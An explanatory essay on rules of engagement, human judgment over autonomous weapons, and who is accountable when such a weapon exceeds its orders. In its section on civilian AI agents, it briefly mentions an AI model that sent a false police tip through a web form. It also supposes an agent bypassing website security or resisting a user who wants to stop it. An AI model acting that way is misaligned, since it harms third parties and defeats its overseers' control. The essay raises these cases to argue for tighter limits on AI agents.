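A government may also relax the policy limits in its rules of engagement. On 2 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" for the operation against Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). The admiral in charge of US forces in the Middle East later sent subordinates a memo about their duty to protect civilians. A defense secretary can remove limits set by policy but not those set by law.

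### What a commander may do without asking

The Standing Rules are permissive outside the United States, where a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or the rules reserve the decision for someone higher. They are restrictive for operations at home, where troops need the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic the rules do not already allow. Cole and colleagues also took a restrictive approach, under which a commander who finds no rule on a subject must assume she has no power beyond self-defence.

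Even abroad, senior leaders keep some powers for themselves. The measures that adapt the Standing Rules to a mission are numbered according to who controls them. Those from 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval, and those from 100 to 199 belong to the combatant commanders, most of whom run whole regions. Lower commanders may use the rest unless someone above withholds them. A commander may tighten a rule that the Secretary has approved but may not loosen it, and must report the change.

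A US unit commander does not need approval to defend her unit. She always has the right and the obligation to defend it against a *hostile act*, which is an attack or other use of force, or *hostile intent*, which is the threat of imminent force. Both terms also cover force that would obstruct the unit's mission. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and people at any level may have to judge imminence from the facts they know at the time. They may use only the force needed to end the threat decisively.

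The rules are different for a *declared hostile force*, such as an enemy army in wartime. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack it without waiting for it to do anything threatening.

Unit commanders can limit when the soldiers under them may fire in self-defence on a mission, even though self-defence may seem to be a personal right. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn treats force in military operations as a matter of public authority and argues that the self-defence provisions of the Standing Rules need recalibrating.

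### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence crews may have only seconds to decide, so commanders reduce much of the decision to fire to three settings. Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight*, it may also fire at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly.

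The settings differ most for unidentified aircraft. The crew may shoot one down under weapons free, but under weapons tight they may fire only if it threatens them. A commander who expects airliners or returning friendly aircraft will therefore avoid weapons free. She can change the setting for every battery with one message. No setting makes it lawful to attack an aircraft the crew knows is an airliner.

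### One smuggler and four decisions

Cole and colleagues included sample messages for an invented operation, Restore Stability, in which a multinational fleet enforces United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. Suppose the captain of a frigate in that fleet meets a cargo ship and suspects it of smuggling.

1. The captain orders the ship to change course. Rule 55 H lets her do this without asking anyone.
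2. The ship ignores her, so she fires warning shots. Rule 23 C lets her decide this too.
3. She wants to stop the ship by shooting at its rudder. Rule 24 B permits such *disabling fire*, but the commander of the operation has *retained* the rule, so she cannot use it until that commander approves.
4. She wants to put sailors aboard without the cooperation of the ship's master. The commander of the whole multinational force has retained that power, so the request goes one level higher.

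If the smugglers shoot at the frigate at any stage, the captain may shoot back without permission.

Now suppose the cargo ship flees into the waters of a neighbouring country, Bravo, which tolerates the smuggling and whose warships have been harassing the fleet. The captain has no permission to enter Bravo's waters to disrupt smuggling. In the sample messages, the operation's commander asks for that permission, and for permission to use force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission. Such a request must explain why the commander needs the new rules and what will happen without them. The commander's superior allows force against interference but refuses entry into Bravo's waters, because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing a diplomatic solution. The captain probably has the best view of the smuggler but may know nothing about the diplomacy, which is a good reason not to leave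 that decision to her.

What a captain may do also depends on nationality, because each country approves rules for its own ships. In a sample table for a four-nation fleet, ships from two countries may use disabling fire, but one of the two needs permission from a higher authority. Ships from only one country may board other vessels.

### Which limits could a machine follow?

Some of these rules are easy to express in software, such as limits on area and time, which a program can check against coordinates and a clock. One sample message in the Standing Rules orders American ships to stay 50 nautical miles from the coasts of two quarrelling countries, and a navigation system could enforce that. A later message lifts the limit and tells the ships to use all means short of armed force to discourage a third country from restarting the fighting, but two experienced captains could disagree about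 what that allows.

A limit on target types works only if the machine can recognise the targets. A commander can require several independent signs before anyone fires, such as a visual sighting, a suspicious flight path and no reply to an electronic challenge. Software can check that each sign is present. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, said in April 2026 that machine-learning systems can fail without warning in conditions unlike those they were trained on. A model trained on aerial images of Houston might do badly over Germany, where the landscape is different.

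Hostile intent is harder to specify. Cole and colleagues list possible signs, including aiming a weapon, coming within firing range and ignoring warnings, but they say no checklist can settle whether intent is hostile. An aircraft might show some of these signs because its crew is lost. The Standing Rules direct American forces to consider whether an aircraft is in distress, whether it has been hijacked and whether its pilot is trying to defect. An AI system could weigh these explanations too, and might do it better than a tired operator. Someone would still have to decide how certain the system must be before it fires, and therefore how much risk to impose on the people in the aircraft.

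Proportionality raises a similar problem. Cole and colleagues provide an 11-step checklist for planned attacks. Software can easily do the second step, checking the target against a list of places that forces may not strike. The tenth step is to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A model might estimate that destroying a bridge would kill four civilians and delay a tank column by a day. Whether the delay justifies the deaths depends partly on the commander's plan, which may change while the weapon is in the air.

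A commander can avoid some of these judgments by setting a stricter limit. A machine that may attack only where it detects no civilians does not have to weigh civilian deaths against military gains, though it still has to detect the civilians. The stricter limit also rules out some lawful attacks.

Someone also has to translate the commander's wishes into such limits. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a training text for American military lawyers, says that lawyers and operators "must speak the same language" when they draft rules. Engineers have to understand that language too if a machine is to follow the rules. Even a typing error could matter. The explanation in the sample message granting the fleet's new power cites rule 20 C, although the new rule is 20 D. A staff officer would probably notice, because 20 C was already in force, but a program that only loaded the message might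 not detect the error.

### The Phalanx gun

For decades, militaries have let machines decide when to fire. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have adopted. During an engagement, it finds a target, judges whether it is a threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result without operator input.

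This is a narrow delegation. The gun defends its own ship against missiles and aircraft, usually far from civilians, and the ship's crew decides when to turn it on. Its limits resemble a rule of engagement that specifies a place, a period and a type of target.

Phalanx shows that a machine can act within such limits, but it is weak evidence for letting a machine hunt for vehicles in a town. ARI notes that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which defend against aircraft and missiles, follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident. A machine-learning system learns its rules from data, and engineers often cannot explain a particular result. A town also contains many more things that the machine must not attack.

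### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on such weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) treated that version as current in May, as did Sari's paper later that year.

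Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. The directive requires realistic testing and legal review, and senior officials must approve many proposed autonomous weapons before development. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

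The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute article suggests that a system defending against drones may need less human input during an attack than a munition that circles over a city looking for a target. At negotiations in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 countries supported a binding standard such as "meaningful human control". American officials rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

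A flexible standard can become very weak under pressure. The same article describes Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that suggested tens of thousands of people in Gaza as targets. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each suggestion before authorising a strike, and the system reportedly had a 10% error rate. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. But if operators cannot realistically find the errors in 20 seconds, their approval adds little judgment.

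### Four proposals from 2026, and an older one

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that the directive has plenty of guidance on developing autonomous weapons but too little on using them. Deveraux thinks the debate concentrates too much on the last seconds before a strike, since people also design the weapon, choose its mission, and decide when and where to launch it. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, Deveraux would treat that planning as sufficient human judgment to launch. Commanders would have to complete a checklist of restrictions for each mission and report mistakes to a shared database, much as the military does with aviation accidents. Deveraux also warns against reserving the power to launch for unnecessarily high ranks.

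In an earlier proposal that fits this approach, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), commanders would first study a very fast weapon in simulations slow enough for people to follow, then set out in an "advance control directive" what it may do. Devitt compares the commander to a patient who writes down which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide for herself. The comparison helps explain why the decisions are made in advance, but a patient risks her own body, while a commander mostly risks other people's lives.

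Sari's analysis shows that not everything can be decided beforehand. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Sari also regards this duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified it. Suppose an operator launches a weapon to find tanks of a certain model in a valley before noon. She can check beforehand that such tanks are lawful targets, but she cannot check the particular tank that the weapon will find, whose crew may be surrendering.

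The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. Sari concludes that this is impossible when the operator has chosen only a category of target, because the duty concerns the actual object the weapon will attack. So either a person must keep checking after launch, or the weapon must do some of the verification. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the individual target, so that lawyers can ask which parts a machine may perform. The proportionality assessment also has to wait, because nobody can complete it without knowing what the target is.

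This is a serious problem for Deveraux's proposal. Planning may be enough when the target is a known radar station on an empty hill, but a good plan for striking a moving target where civilians live would also have to provide for checks after launch.

ARI proposes that Congress require a minimum of five seconds for a person to intervene before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that must react at once. Phalanx needs this exemption because a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, roughly the gun's effective range.

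An operator can press a button in five seconds but can seldom learn in that time whether a vehicle contains soldiers. If Lavender's operators merely rubber-stamped targets when they had 20 seconds, five seconds will not help much when an operator starts with no information. It might help one who has been watching the target for ten minutes. An operator also has far less control over a weapon that fires unless she objects than over one that waits for her approval.

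Senator Adam Schiff introduced a more detailed bill, S. 4697, on 8 June. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. Each weapon would have to complete its attack within a set time and area and against a set group of targets, or stop until people had reviewed the problem. It would also have to keep records of how it chose its targets. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, which a defense secretary can rewrite, but changing the bill's requirements once enacted would take an act of Congress.

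The bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for every attack or class of attacks. It defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be an admiral thousands of miles away. This is close to the arrangement that Deveraux warns against. The bill also requires the commander's review before a weapon takes an action that violates the law, and this clause should be redrafted to forbid such actions.

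Under another provision, drones that lose contact with their operators could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether selecting a whole type of tank would be enough. ARI considers lost communications the best military argument for autonomy, because a drone that must wait for instructions may be useless against an enemy who jams its radio. But nobody can correct a drone's mistakes while it is out of contact. The bill would reduce that danger, though some missions would fail as a result.

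### What could civilian AI agents borrow?

A company could give an AI purchasing agent graded permissions like the frigate captain's. The agent might order paper by itself, ask the office manager before buying furniture, and ask a director before signing a lease. When it asked for more authority, it would have to say why and what would happen if the request were refused. Each manager could tighten the limits set from above but not loosen them.

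The restrictive approach would usually suit such an agent better than the permissive one. The Standing Rules can omit a lot because commanders have years of training in what the law requires and what their superiors expect. If Anthropic had allowed its model to submit only certain kinds of form, such as search boxes, the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have been outside the model's permissions.

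Military practice also offers a simple way to withdraw permission. In the format that Cole and colleagues recommend, each new message lists every rule in force, so a captain needs only the latest one. An AI agent could likewise receive a complete new set of permissions whenever one changed, and pass it on to any agents working for it. However, a ship out of contact will keep following the old rules until the new message arrives, and an agent that checks its permissions only once a day will keep using the old ones until its next check.

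The standing power of self-defence should not extend to AI agents. Under the Standing Rules, forcibly obstructing a mission is a hostile act, and a unit may respond at once. An AI agent with a comparable power to protect its task might try to bypass a website's security or resist a user who wanted to stop it.

Rules of engagement also depend on a hierarchy that most civilian AI agents lack. The captain and the people who approve her requests belong to the same chain of command, and she can be punished for ignoring it. The developer, deployer and user of an AI agent may be three separate companies with no common superior, and their instructions may conflict.

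The largest difference is that rules of engagement, which are usually secret, give no rights to the outsiders they affect. If the captain fires at the smuggler's rudder without the required approval, she has disobeyed an order, but the ship's owner must base any claim on some other law. In commerce, by contrast, a supplier can often enforce a purchase that broke the buyer's secret limits, as with the 150 chairs.

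## Who answers when an autonomous weapon exceeds its orders?

Suppose a brigade commander launches an autonomous drone with orders to attack only tanks of a certain model, in one valley, before noon. At 12:20 it crosses a ridge into the next valley and destroys a bus, killing nine civilians. A prosecutor would ask whether anyone committed a crime, the victims' government would ask whether the commander's country broke international law, and the families would ask whether anyone will compensate them. These questions have different legal tests, so their answers can differ.

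Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the parties have affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

### The commander's own crime

If the commander had sent the drone to kill the passengers, she would be guilty of a war crime, just as if she had used a rifle. But she meant to destroy tanks, so a prosecutor would have to base the case on the risk she took.

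The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that a commander must mean to cause the harm or be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. If tests had shown that the drone left its assigned area on one flight in fifty, she would have known only that it might stray, and the court would probably acquit her. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a stricter test, under which a reckless attack on civilians could be a war crime. A judge applying that test would consider how many people lived in the next valley and whether she had a safer weapon available.

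National military law also covers carelessness. An American officer can face a court-martial for neglecting her duties, for example by skipping the step that loads the drone's boundaries. The penalty would be much lighter than for a war crime, and her own armed forces would decide whether to prosecute.

### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

*Command responsibility* makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish her subordinates' crimes. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although it did not find that he had ordered them. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand in 1946, reasoning that a commander must take the measures within his power to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's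 communications and then blamed him for losing control. A commander who lost contact with a drone because the enemy jammed its radio could make the same complaint.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute states the modern rule. A commander is criminally responsible for a crime committed by forces under her effective control if the crime resulted from her failure to control them properly, she knew or should have known in the circumstances that they were committing it or about to, and she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it or to refer it to the authorities.

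The drone does not fit this rule because war crimes require a guilty mind, which a drone lacks. It has therefore committed no crime for which she could answer, and she cannot punish it or hand it over to prosecutors. She may also have had no warning. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal for notifying legislatures, argues that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no information before the harm occurs. Lack of warning is a strong defence for a first accident but a much weaker one for a second, because by then she knows what the drone can do.

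The rule still covers the people who work with the drone. If a captain deliberately removed the drone's boundaries so that it would attack civilians, and the commander knew and did nothing, she could be responsible for his crime.

Some scholars would extend the rule by treating the weapon as a subordinate. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, argued in 2017 that commanders should be responsible for autonomous weapons under a standard of "dynamic diligence", which includes regularly reassessing what a weapon has learned and adjusting its limits. A negligent commander could then be held responsible without the intent that is usually required. But Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so governments would probably have to amend the treaty or pass national laws. The analogy also changes what the commander has done wrong. Yamashita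 failed to stop soldiers who chose to murder people, whereas a commander under the extended rule could become a war criminal by supervising a machine badly.

### A state cannot disown its forces

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, wrote articles on when states are responsible for wrongful acts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including an army, counts as the state's own. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided it was acting in its official capacity.

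The drone need not itself be a state organ for its acts to be attributed to the state, because the brigade that launched it belongs to one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* applies the same reasoning to systems fielded by a military cyber command. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) also treats attribution to the state as easy, and argues that autonomy complicates only the responsibility of individuals.

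Private law can be more lenient toward a principal. If a human buyer exceeds her authority and the supplier had no good reason to think she had it, her firm can refuse the goods. That is fair to the supplier, which chose to deal with her and could have telephoned the firm. The people on the bus had no such choice and could not have asked to see the army's rules of engagement. The army is more like an employer, who may have to pay for harm an employee causes by disobeying instructions at work.

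Article 7 and *Merrill* deal with different kinds of claim, although they seem to contradict each other. In *Merrill*, the US government could disown its agents' assurances to the wheat farmers, who wanted it to keep a promise that its own regulations forbade. Under Article 7, the victims' government complains that an army broke the law.

Article 2 requires a breach of an international obligation as well as attribution. Many governments hold that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not a breach. The attacking state could therefore accept that the strike was its own act but deny responsibility, arguing that it had tested the drone properly and taken all feasible precautions. The commander's order to stay in the valley would then help the state as evidence of its care.

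A state would find it harder to establish *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that makes compliance impossible. Under Article 23, a state cannot rely on this plea if it helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. A state that fields a weapon knowing that it sometimes strays from its orders has arguably done both.

The victims' government would also need evidence, and the attacking state holds the drone's records. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can have everything needed to prove attribution and disclose none of it at home.

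### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

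The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without alerting the pilot. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified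 the aircraft as its path changed.

Commanders then tried to add a check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but a battery was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

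The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on a summary from US Central Command. In that version, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch. The summary may have called it a launch order because a launch followed. If Hawley is right, the system operated according to its settings, and the order made it do more than the officer intended.

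Neither shooting led to punishment. Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the military charged and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed, and Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence.

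The crews' choices were only a small part of what went wrong. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including classification criteria based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that earlier tests had revealed classification problems, but the warnings never reached operator training. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

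These accidents show that a military can explain a death in detail and still find nobody it wants to punish. Somebody knew about the classification problem, but the people who had a minute to decide did not. Because the accidents were among allies, they don't show how a court would treat civilian deaths.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 that a manufacturer cannot foresee or control everything a learning machine does. Society must then either give up the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of its actions.

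The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer can say she warned the army that the weapon might behave unpredictably. The commander cannot control which target the weapon picks, and the machine cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. On this view, convicting the brigade commander after she had taken every sensible precaution would punish her for bad luck.

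Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that any gap in responsibility results from an institution's choices, not from the technology. A commander who authorises attacks on certain targets within certain limits delegates the execution but remains responsible for it. She may not lawfully use a weapon in a setting where she cannot reliably understand how it will behave, so its unpredictability is a reason to blame her if she does. Filler adds that human decisions under stress are also opaque, and that a log of what the system considered may be better evidence than a soldier's memory. But a log only shows how the strike happened, and a person must still answer for it.

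Filler's argument is strongest when the drone stays within its limits, because then the commander authorised what it did. The bus was outside those limits, so her blame depends on whether she should have foreseen that the drone might exceed them. Filler also cites the Navy captain who loses her command after a collision that happened while she slept. A navy can reasonably remove an officer on those grounds, but it would need stronger grounds to imprison her. Sparrow's opponents can usually find someone who should explain a death or lose a post, though that person may not deserve a criminal conviction.

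The Patriot shootings partly support Filler, since people had written the criteria, cut the training and left the batteries in automatic mode. But so many people contributed over so many years that no individual's part looked criminal, which shows that a gap in responsibility can exist even when humans made every important decision.

Governments disagree about whether the law needs to change. Russia and the United States say existing law is enough, while others want new rules to close gaps in accountability, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. On 21 November 2026, a review conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. It told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding its legal form, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

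The details of that instrument could affect who is to blame. In an April 2026 summary quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the group's chair asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters and that people can deactivate it in time. If the drone had to meet those standards, investigators could ask who had certified it and who had failed to stop it at noon.

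### Ninety seconds to approve a target

A commander can be in a similar position when software only recommends targets and she must approve each one. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a strike. An ally supplied the AI model, and its recommendation has a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff spent 16 hours studying the target, and she has met none of them. Her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her. Australian law holds her responsible for a recommendation that she "cannot fully audit", and no published doctrine sets the standard she must meet.

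If the target is a family home, she will probably have a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, because she believed the recommendation. It is harder to say whether she did everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which covers decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, argues that a party cannot excuse itself by citing time pressure it created. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was coming at them. If a strike has to happen within 90 seconds only because headquarters wants to hit more targets per day, the fault lies mainly with headquarters.

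The Cove proposes that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data before the commander approves. For larger risks, a second officer would also have to agree. The legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and the unit would keep a record for later review. The legal officer's question is the most useful safeguard, because a confidence score of 0.94 does not show what data the model used. But if all the evidence came from the ally, nobody may be able to answer that question honestly in 30 seconds, and the commander should then refuse approval.

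Such records could also concentrate blame on whoever gave the last approval. Filler warns that senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge or control, leaving the lowest ranks accountable. To prevent this, the records would have to show who chose the model and who set the time limit.

### Compensation without a conviction

The families of the nine passengers could receive money even if nobody committed a war crime, but only from someone who is willing to pay or whom a court can compel. Responsibility under the Commission's articles is usually a matter between governments. The commentary on Article 28 accepts that a wrongful act may also have consequences for people other than states, but it creates no court where they could claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. The families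 would therefore probably fail in their own courts, and the attacking state's courts may refuse to hear claims about combat.

An older case shows that the three questions can have very different answers. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew, not the software, decided to fire. The Navy disciplined nobody. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit by victims' families against the US government and the companies that had made parts of Aegis, because American law bars such claims over combat. Iran had sued the United States before the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on responsibility. As part of the settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting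 legal liability. The families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others.

That payment took almost eight years and depended on a government willing to bring the case. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a more regular route, in which states would answer for "war torts", her term for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, whether or not any individual was guilty. This would suit the bus case well, because the families would not have to prove what the commander knew. It would deter less if the payments were small compared with the cost of the weapons. A state could start paying such claims voluntarily before the experts in Geneva finish their draft.
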